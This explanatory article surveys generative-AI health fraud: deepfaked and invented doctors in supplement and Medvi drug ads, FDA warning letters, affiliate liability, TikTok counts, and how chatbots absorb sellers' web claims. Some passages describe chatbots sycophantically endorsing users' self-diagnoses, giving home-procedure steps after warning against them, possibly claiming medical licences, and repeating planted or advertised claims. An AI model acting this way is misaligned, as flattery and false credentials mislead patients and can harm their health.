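# Misuse of health chatbots and generative AI for unproven treatments, scams, forged prescriptions and false insurance claims

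## What counts as misuse, and who is deceived

Misuse of generative AI in health care means using it with intent to deceive or to gain unlawfully, usually to sell a treatment, obtain a medicine or collect insurance money. A related problem is that some chatbots patients consult repeat sellers' claims or present themselves as licensed doctors, and it is not always clear that anyone intended this. These kinds of fraud existed before generative AI, and researchers are still working out how much difference it makes.

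### Generative AI, language models and health chatbots

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a question. Most chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, are built on one.

Nan (2026), in the research review *Generative AI and health misinformation*, points out that these models are trained to predict plausible wording and do not verify facts, which explains much about their errors. These errors, usually called hallucinations, are outputs with no basis in a verifiable source or established evidence. A hallucination may contradict a document the user supplied or add something no source supports, such as an invented journal reference, and it often reads as confidently as a correct answer. Developers have reduced the problem, for instance by having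 the model look up documents before it answers, but the improvement is uneven and incomplete. Nan also warns that studies of older models may overstate the failings of newer ones.

A health chatbot is a chatbot that someone has built, marketed or set up for giving health advice. The category has no sharp boundary, because people also ask general chatbots about their health. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets American users connect their medical records to the chatbot. An earlier trial version had a separate space for health questions, but people with access to it had more than 70% of their health conversations outside it.

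How the law treats an AI system depends more on the maker's stated purpose than on the user's. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some AI systems as medical devices if their makers intend them to diagnose or treat disease, but Nan notes that consumer chatbots mostly fall outside those rules. OpenAI's executives stressed at the July launch that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

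*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, in which 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 22% to learn about treatments. Nearly all users (95%) found the information at least somewhat helpful, but that measures satisfaction and is weak evidence of accuracy. Some of the other reasons matter more for deception. Of all adults, 22% used chatbots because they cost little or nothing, 18% because the subject was uncomfortable to talk about, and 15% for help in deciding whether to see a doctor. These people may never reach a professional who could have caught a bad answer.

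### Harm without a deceiver

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report in a medical journal, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Too much bromide causes bromism, a poisoning that can bring on psychosis. In hospital he grew more paranoid, hallucinated and tried to escape. His blood held 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks.

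The case report doesn't describe anyone trying to deceive the man. It mentions no seller who passed the bromide off as food, and the experiment was his own idea.

How much the chatbot contributed is less certain than many retellings suggest. Santhanam (2025) wrote in the PBS News article *Using an AI chatbot for therapy or health advice?* that ChatGPT had suggested the swap, but the doctors never saw the conversation. The man told them he had read that bromide can replace chloride, and they thought ChatGPT's answer had probably concerned some other purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5, an early version, what could replace chloride, its reply also included bromide. It contained a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The evidence shows only that a model of that generation could produce such an answer and that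 the patient remembered reading something like it.

The case fits a pattern that goes beyond hallucination, in which a chatbot's answer is technically correct but medically inappropriate. *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice*, a university article by Spivey, describes the work of Monica Agrawal, a computer scientist at Duke University who studies such answers. Her team collected 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found that patients' questions are very different from the exam questions developers usually use to test the models. Patients often name a diagnosis they have already settled on and ask for the next step, or ask for the dose of a drug that may be the wrong one. Models tend to go along with this because users like answers that agree with them. In one conversation, the chatbot warned that only a professional should carry out a certain procedure, then gave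 the steps for doing it at home. Similarly, "What can replace chloride?" has a sound answer in chemistry, but a doctor would have wanted to know what the replacement was for.

Other claims of harm belong in the same category, if they prove true. A man in Florida sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had delayed his care for a blood clot in the lung. The case concerns an allegedly defective product and involves no fraudster.

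### Where misuse begins

A seller of joint supplements might have an AI system generate a video of a doctor who does not exist. The video is a deepfake, meaning an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or film that passes for a genuine one. The seller wanted a falsehood, and the software produced it as asked. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) attributes the intent in such cases to the person who exploits the system, not to the model.

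The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A chatbot that was more accurate and asked more questions might well have protected the man who took bromide. It would not stop the supplement seller, and might even help him, since a better model can write a better script. The useful measures against him are safeguards that make an AI system refuse or block harmful requests, and checks by whoever carries or reads the advertisement.

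Some cases are hard to classify. A seller might plant false claims on websites that a chatbot later draws on when a patient asks about the product. The seller meant to deceive, but the company that runs the chatbot did not, and the patient sees only the answer. A chatbot that tells a user it holds a medical licence is also hard to classify. Someone may have instructed it to say so, or the model may have made up the claim while playing a doctor, and the patient cannot tell which.

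### False information and unproven treatments

Misinformation is false information, whatever the intent behind it, and disinformation is the part of it that somebody makes or spreads in order to mislead. Modi and colleagues keep "misinformation" for falsehoods that people spread inadvertently, whereas Nan uses it broadly for health claims that are inaccurate, misleading or unsupported by evidence. The broad sense is more convenient here because it is usually much easier to establish that a claim is false than to establish the motive of the person who made it. The planted claim about the supplement is disinformation when the seller writes it. If a chatbot repeats it and a patient passes it on to a friend in good faith, it is still misinformation, though neither the chatbot's company nor the patient was trying to mislead.

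An unproven treatment is one that someone sells for a condition without adequate evidence that it works for that condition. The same substance can therefore be a sound treatment for one illness and an unproven one for another. Bromide is an example. The physician E. Q. Seguin told a New York medical meeting in 1877 that bromides had come into use for "an almost endless list of diseases", largely because they quieted people. The record of the meeting, *The Abuse and Use of Bromides*, shows that he also had a method for treating epilepsy with them. Bromides later appeared in many over-the-counter medicines for insomnia, hysteria and anxiety. According to the 2025 case report, bromism may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century. The FDA eliminated the use of bromide between 1975 and 1989.

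"Unproven" does not mean "disproved". A treatment is disproved, for practical purposes, when good studies have looked for its effect and failed to find it. For example, large trials of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine found no benefit in hospital patients with COVID-19. The claim that it cures the disease is one of six false health claims that Modi and colleagues used to test chatbots. Many remedies sold online have never had a trial of that kind, and a few may work. An advertisement that promises proven results still misstates the evidence if nobody has produced the proof, even if the treatment later turns out to work.

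An unproven treatment can be legal. American doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for a use that the FDA has not approved. Under certain conditions, pharmacies may also lawfully supply compounded drugs, which they mix for patients and which the FDA does not approve. The legality of these practices does not establish whether the drug works. Conversely, a person may use a forged prescription to obtain an effective medicine.

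### Three deceived parties

Intent is hard to observe, and so is the use of AI, which leaves no reliable trace in many finished documents. It is usually easier to identify who received the false material and acted on it. Grouping cases by who was deceived also puts together those that the same check could have stopped.

| Deceived party | What reaches them | What the deceiver is after | What could catch it |
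|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | An advertisement with an invented doctor, a chatbot answer that carries a seller's claim, a false medical credential | A sale, or the patient's trust | The advertising platform's review, the chatbot's safeguards, a public register of doctors, the patient's own doubts |
| Pharmacy or prescriber | A forged prescription, or false information from a supposed patient | A medicine | A call to the named prescriber, an examination, the patient's earlier records |
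| Insurer | A false claim with invented or altered records behind it | A payment | A claims reviewer, a comparison with the clinic's own records |

A forged prescription is a document falsely presented as a licensed prescriber's order for a medicine. The same category includes false information as simple as a wrong body weight on an online form, sent to a service that prescribes without seeing patients in person.

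The rows differ in how well the people being deceived are protected. Pharmacists and insurers have professional reasons to be suspicious, and they can check documents against their records. A patient watching a video at home has little protection beyond whatever filtering the platform or the chatbot's developer has already done. AI-made fakes would probably deceive these patients most easily, but this prediction needs evidence.

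Misuse can also harm someone other than the person deceived. A forged prescription deceives the pharmacist but may harm the person who takes the medicine. Patients can be the targets of a deceptive advertisement or make false claims themselves. A single scheme can also fit more than one row of the table. For example, a clinic might attract patients with an invented specialist and then bill their insurers for treatment it never gave.

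### What AI may change

All three kinds of fraud are older than AI. Nineteenth-century newspapers carried advertisements for quack cures, forgers have long used stolen prescription pads, and dishonest clinics have long billed for visits that never took place. The use of AI in a fraud therefore doesn't show that AI made the fraud possible.

Nan argues that generative AI loosens the limits that expertise, labour and coordination used to place on how much content people could produce. Modi and colleagues expect health disinformation that is persuasive, easy to scale and closely targeted. These are reasons to expect some effect, but they concern what the technology can do, not how many frauds people commit with it. That number depends on at least five things that need to be settled with evidence.

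The most obvious difference is cost. An AI-generated doctor is cheaper than an actor in a white coat, but the actor's fee may never have been a large part of an advertising campaign's cost. It is unclear whether the saving leads to frauds that would otherwise have been unprofitable.

A forger who can make a thousand documents still has to get each one past somebody, so volume helps only where checking is slow or expensive. Volume can also expose a scheme, because repeated templates and stock phrases are among the patterns that Nan thinks software can help detect.

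Clumsy wording used to expose some fakes, and language models have largely removed that clue, though it is unclear how often anyone relied on it. Fluent writing does not help a forged medical letter deceive an insurer that compares the claim with the clinic's appointment book, but it may help a great deal when the reader has only the letter.

Personal tailoring is the most speculative of the five. Modi and colleagues foresee systems that gather information about a person and refine their messages over repeated attempts. Evidence would have to show that fraudsters do this, and that tailored messages sell more than a single generic video shown to a million people.

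Research that Nan reviews finds that convincing fake audio and video now take less technical skill to make, and a language model can supply the script. If this makes fraud easier, the documented cases should include newcomers, such as patients or small clinics with no history of forgery, as well as established groups working faster.

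## Advertising with invented doctors and patients

A seller who advertises a treatment with an invented doctor also needs a script, satisfied patients, a way to reach buyers, an order page and a way to collect payment. Generative AI can produce the doctor, the script and the patients at almost no cost. It helps less with reaching buyers and hardly at all with collecting payment, and for both the seller depends on companies that could refuse the business.

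### The steps of a sale

Sellers either invent an expert or impersonate a real one. AAP FactCheck's *AI doctors targeting Australians on Facebook* describes invented doctors whose profiles list qualifications and show them in white coats, often with a stethoscope. A "Dr Garcia", supposedly from Melbourne, had more than 1,300 followers and claimed to belong to the "Australia Medical Association team", though the real body is called the Australian Medical Association.

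Viewers have little besides appearance and manner to judge a doctor in a video by. Pearson (2026), in *Gen Z seems to appreciate TikTok doctors*, writes that health influencers get plenty of leeway if they seem knowledgeable and caring, look polished and have medical accessories. Image and video generators can produce all of this. An invented doctor won't have an entry in a medical register, but someone scrolling through videos probably won't check.

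Impersonating real people lets sellers exploit reputations that already exist. Full Fact's *Revealed* traces TikTok and Instagram videos that use the faces of real academics to sell supplements. In one script, the speaker recommends ten plant extracts for menopausal symptoms, says that women they work with sleep better, and asks husbands to pass the video on. The account's profile links to a shop that sells such products.

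Language models can produce scripts like this in bulk. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, describe a test in which researchers used a public model to generate 102 false articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes. Other tools made 20 realistic images in under two minutes. Sellers probably do not need so much text. Some advertisements for the drug seller Medvi, the best-documented case of 2026, used identical scripts for several invented people, so generating faces saved more work there than generating text.

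Advertisers can invent patients as easily as doctors. They can use AI to generate a picture of a smiling customer, or to change the face in someone else's before-and-after photographs. The altered photographs may show real weight loss that had nothing to do with the product. In December 2025, 35 state attorneys general complained to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, about AI-made before-and-after pictures in weight-loss advertisements, according to Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*.

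Sellers can reach buyers by paying a platform for advertisements or by building an audience. Which?'s *Social media platforms are failing to block dubious health ads* describes paid advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that impersonated doctors and falsely claimed the backing of medical bodies. Unpaid videos can also reach large audiences. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* reports that in February 2026 the fact-checking group found 18 TikTok accounts with AI-generated doctors within hours, and that some of their videos had up to 14 million views. TikTok removes such accounts, but The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’* reports that some have reappeared within the hour.

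*当“AI神医”涌入社交平台* (2026), a Chinese news article from 澎湃新闻, describes how two Spanish fact-checking teams investigated who earns money from such audiences. One team, Maldita.es, identified 25 Instagram accounts that posed as health advisers behind AI-made faces. All had Meta's blue verification badge. Together they had more than five million followers and over 389 million views, and they earned a commission on supplements sold through Amazon. One was a "Siberian village doctor" called Baba Matryona, who claimed to have a scientific method for completely reversing high blood pressure. Her profile linked to a shop selling a hydration powder. Accounts of this kind can reportedly sell for up to €26,000, presumably because of their followers, since anyone can make the videos.

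The other team, at Spain's public broadcaster, examined an Instagram character called "Sofía Salud en Casa", who had more than 240,000 followers and recommended putting onion slices on the feet and castor oil in the navel. She announced that her health e-book would be half price for 48 hours, but it had cost €12.99 all along. A website linked to a second AI-made character sold the same book under the same contact address, so one operator probably ran both. False discounts are much older than AI, but a language model can write a sales page and most of its code.

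AI gives sellers almost no help in collecting payment. They still need a card processor, a marketplace account or a commission scheme, and somebody has to ship any goods. Which? warns that some advertisers on Meta's platforms may take the money and never deliver. An invented face also stops protecting the seller at the point of payment, because the money has to reach a real account.

### The Norman Swan deepfakes

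Norman Swan is an Australian doctor known for his health programmes on the national broadcaster, ABC. In 2025, advertisements on Facebook and Instagram used his face and a cloned version of his voice to sell supplements with no proven benefit. This second wave of such advertisements also impersonated celebrities such as Adele and Rebel Wilson. *Public trust in medical guidance*, from the AI Incident Database's public collection of reported harms involving AI, summarises an investigation by ABC's programme *7.30*.

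The rest of the operation was conventional. Deceptive redirects took people who clicked to shops selling products such as "Glyco Balance" and "Keto Flow + ACV" under alias brands. Some sales ran through subscriptions, so a single order could lead to repeated automatic debits from the buyer's account. Investigators reportedly linked the advertisements to businesses in Australia and New Zealand.

The database lists financial and health harms, and Australians with chronic health problems are among the people affected. It doesn't include the number of buyers or any medical details. It is good evidence that the campaign existed and took people's money, but weaker evidence that the supplements injured anyone.

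Swan at least knew that someone had stolen his face and could object publicly. AMA's *Deepfake “doctors” are a problem* presents the American Medical Association's framework, which lists seven ways to protect physicians' identities and close legal gaps. Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026) reports that the association also wants platforms to remove impersonations faster. It adds that California already requires disclosure on AI-made advertisements and in May was debating an explicit ban on doctor deepfakes. Identity rights protect only real doctors, so when a seller invents one, someone else has to notice the fraud and complain.

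### Medvi

Medvi, a company run from Los Angeles, sells compounded drugs online, mainly for weight loss and erectile dysfunction. Most of its weight-loss products contain semaglutide or tirzepatide, the active ingredients of approved medicines such as Wegovy and Zepbound. Both are GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite. On 2 April 2026, the New York Times profiled the founder, Matthew Gallagher, as a man who had used AI to build a company on track for $1.8 billion in sales that year. Its only full-time employees were Gallagher and his brother, though it also used contractors and outside agencies. The newspaper had access to the company's accounts to verify its revenue and profits.

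Gallagher has been open about how he used AI. Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* lists its uses as writing software code and website text, making images and videos for advertisements, and handling customer service. He used the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the image generator Midjourney and the video generator Runway. Other companies supplied the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance, so two people could run Medvi, which EMARKETER's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* calls a middleman. Unlike in the supplement scams, a customer drawn in by a fake doctor could then get a prescription from a real one and receive a real drug.

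A page on Medvi's website offered an unproven treatment, tirzepatide as a tablet, although the FDA has approved the drug for weight loss only as an injection. Dupré reports in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* that there is no evidence that the tablet helps anyone lose weight, and a neurosurgeon she interviewed said that none has been published. In November 2025, a customer who had bought such tablets through Medvi sued two of the companies behind them, though not Medvi itself. The customer argues that tirzepatide is a large molecule that digestive enzymes destroy before it can reach the blood. By comparison, an approved semaglutide tablet needs an absorption enhancer to get about 1% of the drug into the bloodstream.

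The allegation about altered patient photographs is the best established, because Gallagher has partly confirmed it. In May 2025, the magazine Futurism traced before-and-after pictures on a Medvi website to photographs that had circulated online for years. Somebody had used AI to swap the faces. Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales* quotes a New York Times passage that reports much the same, and Gallagher acknowledged to the Times that the early site had used such images. The Times also wrote that Medvi had stopped using fabricated before-and-after pictures, but Dupré says this was untrue. The early site also had a problem that did not depend on AI, since at least one real practitioner it listed told Futurism that he had nothing to do with the company.

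The fake doctors appeared mainly in Facebook advertisements. Buntz found a "Dr. Robert Whitworth" promoting Medvi's erectile dysfunction product from a page that Facebook categorised as an entertainment website. The page gave a street address in Montana that does not seem to exist. Another advertiser called himself "Professor Albust Dongledore". Reporters at Business Insider found a "Dr. Matthew Anderson MD" with an Angolan phone number, on an account once associated with a gospel musician, and a "Dr. Spencer Langford MD" connected with a clothing shop in the Republic of Congo. Some of the images contained garbled text or the watermark of Google's Gemini.

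Many accounts of the case give the number of advertisements, which can be mistaken for the number of fake doctors. On 3 April, Buntz searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on its platforms, for "medvi" and got more than 5,000 active results. After Business Insider put its findings to Gallagher, the number fell to about 2,800. Both figures count advertisements that matched a keyword, and a single video can appear in many of them. Buntz writes that "many" of the 5,000 ran under apparently fabricated physicians, but nobody seems to have sorted them all. Moneywise repeats an allegation that more than 800 Facebook accounts belonged to fake doctors, but that figure comes from a social media post and deserves much less weight than the cases that reporters checked by name.

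Gallagher's replies are hard to reconcile. He told Business Insider that Medvi's policy was to disclose when an actor or AI played a doctor, or not to use one, and that the company worked to take down ads by affiliates who broke this rule. Affiliates are outside advertisers whom a company pays for each customer they bring in, and Gallagher said they accounted for "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising. On social media, he compared the AI doctors to the stock photographs that marketers have always bought. The comparison is fair for an anonymous figure in a white coat, but not for "Dr. Robert Whitworth", who had a name, a medical title and his own page.

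In a statement of 8 April, Gallagher said that Medvi had only recently become aware of advertisements with "potentially AI-generated medical practitioners" and now prohibited them. But a notice at the bottom of Medvi's site warned that people in its advertisements "may be actors or AI portraying doctors and are not licensed medical professionals". Unless the company had added the notice only days earlier, someone there had foreseen the practice. Gallagher did not address the AI-made patients in the statement, and Medvi did not answer when Dupré asked whether using them was ethical.

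### What the FDA objected to

On 20 February 2026, six weeks before the profile, the FDA sent Medvi a warning letter about the website medvi.io. According to Buntz, the agency objected that the site falsely suggested Medvi had compounded the semaglutide and tirzepatide itself, when pharmacies had. Dupré adds that this suggestion came partly from pictures of bottles and vials with Medvi's name on them. The FDA also said that the phrase "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" and a similar one about Mounjaro and Zepbound falsely implied that it had approved or evaluated the compounded products.

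Neither writer lists invented doctors or altered photographs among the FDA's objections. The FDA warned that its list might not be complete, so the letter does not clear Medvi of anything else. It is still wrong to cite the letter as an official finding about AI-made doctors, as some commentary on the case invites readers to do.

The reason for this focus is legal. Foley & Lardner's *GLP‑1 Compliance*, a law firm's briefing, explains that a compounded drug counts as misbranded if its advertising or promotion is false or misleading. Selling a misbranded drug across state lines is illegal. The FDA can therefore show a violation from a false or misleading sentence on a website, without establishing who made the pictures or whether AI was involved.

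Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi among the 30 telehealth companies sent letters that the FDA announced on 3 March. Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding* reports that the agency had reviewed the firms' websites in December 2025 and used much the same wording throughout the letters, telling sellers that "compounded drug products are not FDA-approved". Another of the letters, FDA's *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX* (2026), has the same date as Medvi's and concerns the same two drugs.

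An earlier wave of letters had begun in September 2025 and included FDA's *directmeds.com, Inc. dba DirectMeds* (2025), which followed a review of the seller's website the month before. A third wave, of 25 letters, became public on 16 June 2026. Some recipients had claimed that their drugs came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy", according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026). McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA takes aim at misleading claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs* (2026) counts more than 40 letters from late 2025, which brings the total to more than 95 in under a year.

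The FDA gave the companies in the March wave of warning letters 15 days to respond and threatened legal action, including product seizures and court orders, against those that did not fix the problems. The letters themselves were not fines or court rulings. The process is also slow by the standards of online advertising. About two months passed between the review of the websites and the February letters, whereas the number of Medvi advertisements on Meta fell by nearly half within days of a reporter's questions.

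### Who answers for an affiliate

Medvi's main defence was that the FDA letter concerned a different business. Gallagher said that an affiliate marketing agency ran medvi.io, that Medvi's own site was medvi.org, and that his company had "never received a letter from the FDA". He told Business Insider that the marketer had used Medvi's name without permission and had since taken the site down.

This account has problems. The FDA addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi". When Futurism first examined medvi.io in 2025, the site had no notice about affiliates and sent enquiries to a medvi.org e-mail address. Dupré also found that when the FDA did its review in December 2025, the medvi.org homepage showed the same AI-made bottles that the agency later called misleading. Medvi did not reply when she asked who the affiliate was and when it had taken over medvi.io. An affiliate may well have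 been running medvi.io by then, but that would not explain the bottles on Medvi's own homepage.

American advertising law gives sellers only limited protection in such cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising. Under its Endorsement Guides, an advertiser can be liable for misleading endorsements of its products and should instruct its endorsers, monitor them and act when they break the rules. Moneywise notes that the guides now cover virtual endorsers and fake personas. The FDA takes a similar position on drug sellers. In FDA's *FITISH* (2026), a letter from the June wave, the agency told the company that the company itself was responsible for complying with federal law.

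In Medvi's case, whether the company supervised the people selling in its name matters more than who made the fake doctors. Supervision would not have been difficult, because anyone could find the advertisements with a one-word search of a public library of advertisements, and several of the doctors had absurd names. If affiliates accounted for "maybe 30%" of the advertising, about 70% came from outside the affiliate programme. It is unclear how many of the fake doctors appeared in each share.

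Affiliates have a strong incentive to mislead because they earn money only when a customer arrives. A consumer filed a proposed class action over this arrangement in California on 20 March 2026, alleging that Medvi benefited from spam. The suit cites an e-mail with the subject line "This might be the easiest way to start Ozempic", which came from a nonsensical address and led to a Medvi page through a link with tracking codes. Such codes usually show which affiliate should get the commission, so a company can also use them to find out who is sending it customers. The suit seeks $1,000 per e-mail for a group of at least 100,000 people, or at least $100 million if each received one. The court has yet to test these allegations.

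In July 2025, the FTC charged a similar business, NextMed, which sold access to doctors who could prescribe GLP-1 drugs, with using fake reviews and testimonials, making deceptive claims about cost and weight loss, and hiding contract terms. NextMed agreed to a settlement that included $150,000 for refunds, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC settles with Nextmed over deceptive claims, fake reviews*, and the FTC later finalized an order against the company and its principals. This is a small sum for a market in which Medvi alone sold $401 million worth of products in 2025. Still, the case shows that the FTC can use ordinary rules on deception against companies that invent patients, whatever tool they use to do it.

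In September 2025, the National Consumers League and other groups asked the FTC to investigate Medvi and five other telehealth companies. Their request does not establish wrongdoing. A more recent suit against Hims & Hers, a much larger telehealth seller, concerns privacy and billing, not fake doctors. The FTC (2026) announced that five states joined that suit in November.

### Hallam's count of TikTok videos

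Individual cases cannot show how common AI-made health advice is. The most widely reported attempt to measure it is *1 in 5 top TikTok videos in life-impacting industries are now AI-generated*, a study by the British digital marketing agency Hallam. The Guardian covered the study on 27 July 2026. Hallam opened a new TikTok account, so that earlier viewing would not shape the results, and searched for 25 terms on health, money, education, careers and public information. It collected 1,198 of the top videos, or about 48 per term. Reviewers then checked each one for signs of AI, such as synthetic voices, odd visuals, repetitive scripts and AI-generated music.

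They found such signs in 235 videos, or 19.6%. The figure for health was 40%, which most headlines used. It is the average of five search terms with very different results: 84% for "health tips", 44% for "fitness", 28% for "doctor advice", 24% for "nutrition tips" and 18% for "mental health tips". Without "health tips", the average would be below 29%. The "doctor advice" result is the most relevant to fake doctors, though it does not measure how many of those videos contained one.

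TikTok objected that the findings came "from a marketing agency with commercial interests" and did not accurately reflect its platform. Hallam does have commercial interests, and its article advises brands on their use of AI. But the agency published its method, and its interests do not by themselves make its counts wrong. The second objection is stronger, because the top results for 25 chosen searches are not a sample of everything on TikTok. They do show what a new user would have found with those searches.

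A more serious problem is that Hallam's category covers "AI-assisted" as well as AI-generated videos, so a real doctor's video with an AI-generated soundtrack could be counted. The reviewers judged by eye and ear, and Hallam does not estimate how often they were wrong. The reviewers also did not check whether the advice was true. Hallam cites earlier research that found misinformation in 52% of top mental health videos on TikTok, but Hallam found signs of AI in only 18% of its own mental health sample. The samples differ, but if both figures are roughly right, people must have made most of the misleading videos on that subject without visible help from AI.

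Another company, the video-editing software maker Kapwing, checked 10,742 TikTok videos under popular tags for what it called "AI slop". Search Engine Journal reports that 33% of the videos under health tags fit that label, which is not far from Hallam's average. For fitness, however, Kapwing's figure was 1.6% and Hallam's was 44%. The two companies sampled differently, and "slop" is a narrower category than any sign of AI assistance, so neither figure is safe to quote without its definition.

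The Next Web reports that the top AI-generated videos in the study averaged 2.5 million views, but that figure covers only the most successful videos. Across the whole sample, videos with signs of AI averaged fewer likes than the others (44,500 against 69,400) but about 9% more shares. EMARKETER's *TikTok’s AI-created health content raises new risks for platform users* reports that TikTok removed the examples the Guardian had flagged. One promoted "Hyalethinap Plus Pro Max", a supplement for hair, nails and joints that Hallam could not find anywhere else online.

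### Belief, purchases and injuries

In their review, Baydili and colleagues treat the production of false content, its spread, its credibility, changes in behaviour and clinical harm as separate outcomes, and warn that evidence for one is not evidence for the next. People can see an advertisement without believing it, or believe it without buying the product.

They base their claims about credibility largely on an experiment that Spitale and colleagues published in 2023. The researchers showed 697 people tweets written either by human users or by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Participants rated false tweets as true more often when GPT-3 had written them, and they had trouble telling which tweets came from the model. The team had registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

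The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so the advantage may have grown. But the experiment compared GPT-3 with ordinary Twitter users, while a supplement seller who turns to AI is replacing a copywriter. GPT-3 might have done worse against a professional. Tweets also lack an invented doctor's face, voice and white coat. Another study in the review, by Xie and Li, used AI-generated health news and found that the source, emotional framing and channel all affected how well people recognised misinformation. This fits the idea that an invented doctor makes a false claim more convincing, but it does not measure how much a video of one adds to sales.

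In a randomised study by Loomba and colleagues, exposure to online misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, though intentions are easier to change than habits or prescriptions. Baydili and colleagues caution that the study doesn't establish an effect of the same size for AI-made material.

Medvi's sales don't prove that fake doctors sell drugs. The company reported 250,000 customers by the end of 2025, when demand for cheaper versions of expensive weight-loss drugs was very high, and many customers might have bought without seeing a doctor in an advertisement. A fair test would be to show an advertisement with the invented doctor to one group and the same advertisement without the doctor to a similar group, then compare the orders. Online advertisers routinely run such comparisons, so some sellers may already know the answer, but they have little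 reason to publish it.

A few cases show people acting on what they saw. In Albania in 2025, a Facebook video used the likeness of Skënder Brataj, an emergency physician, to promote a miracle cream, and the AI Incident Database records that some people contacted or visited emergency services to ask for it. Followers of "Sofía Salud en Casa" wrote in the comments that they had tried her remedies. The national medical director of England's health service told reporters that many clinicians were seeing more patients who were worried and confused because of false advice. None of these reports documents an injury.

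Baydili and colleagues found very little evidence linking AI-made health misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm. Such evidence is difficult to collect because researchers would have to establish that a patient saw the advertisement, believed it, bought the product or gave up another treatment because of it, and was harmed as a result. Patients may not remember which video persuaded them, and doctors may not ask. The most likely harm from relying on onion slices is a delay in getting proper treatment, and doctors rarely record a video as the cause. A compounded injection can cause side effects even if it was advertised honestly, so a customer's injury would not be enough to show that the fake doctor was to blame.

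## How chatbots come to recommend unproven treatments

When a chatbot repeats a seller's claim, the patient may not see a seller, whereas someone watching a video of an invented doctor at least sees a person recommending a product. The seller may even have written the claim without thinking of chatbots.

### From a seller's page to an answer

Suppose a private clinic claims on its website that injections of stem cells, which can develop into other kinds of cell, help children with autism. The clinic has no good evidence for this, but its page looks professional, mentions research and quotes grateful parents. A chatbot can pick up the claim from its training data or from a web search.

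Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has gathered web pages since 2007, as a researcher explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. A model trained on the clinic's page, or on other pages that repeat its claim, may learn to associate stem cells with improvement in autism. The model has no dependable record of where it learned this, so it usually can't tell the patient that the source was a clinic.

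Many chatbots also search the web when asked a question and write their answers from the pages they find, so a new page can influence answers before the model is retrained. The answers usually include links, but to find the clinic behind a claim, a patient has to open the link and work out who runs the site.

Chatbots condense the material they draw on. A parent visiting a clinic's website would see a price list, a booking form and the clinic's logo above the testimonials. A chatbot's summary tends to omit these details because they have no bearing on whether the treatment works, but it keeps the clinic's claim, often in the same even tone as a sentence from a university hospital. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that such summaries can hide disagreement and gaps in the evidence, and that models may not recognise an unreliable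 source.

Chatbots have more trouble catching false claims that are made in a medical tone. Live Science describes a study from January 2026 in which popular chatbots often failed to recognise false health claims written in confident, medical-sounding language. In one case, this led a chatbot to recommend inserting garlic cloves into the rectum.

The best controlled evidence that commercial text can change a chatbot's answer comes from drug advertising. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes an experiment at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. Researchers gave 12 AI models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, either alone or preceded by a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the share rose from zero to 100%.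 In a subset of answers written in the models' own words, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement, although a larger share repeated its information or claims.

The result is less alarming for unproven treatments because the models often switched between drugs that were all suitable for the patient, and the advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. Advertisements may sway models more easily when several treatments are reasonable than when the evidence is against the product. But these advertisements were labeled, and a model may treat a clinic's unlabeled article about stem cells like any other article about autism.

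### Stem cell clinics as sources

A study from Simon Fraser University in Canada gives the clearest evidence that sellers' pages turn up in chatbots' answers. The university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes how Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences, and his team asked six chatbots common questions about stem cells, such as whether they can cure Alzheimer's disease, are good for autism or can help with cerebral palsy. Businesses sell stem cell treatments for all three conditions, but Snyder says that confirming any benefit will take much more research. The team asked the questions in London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto, in case location changed the answers.

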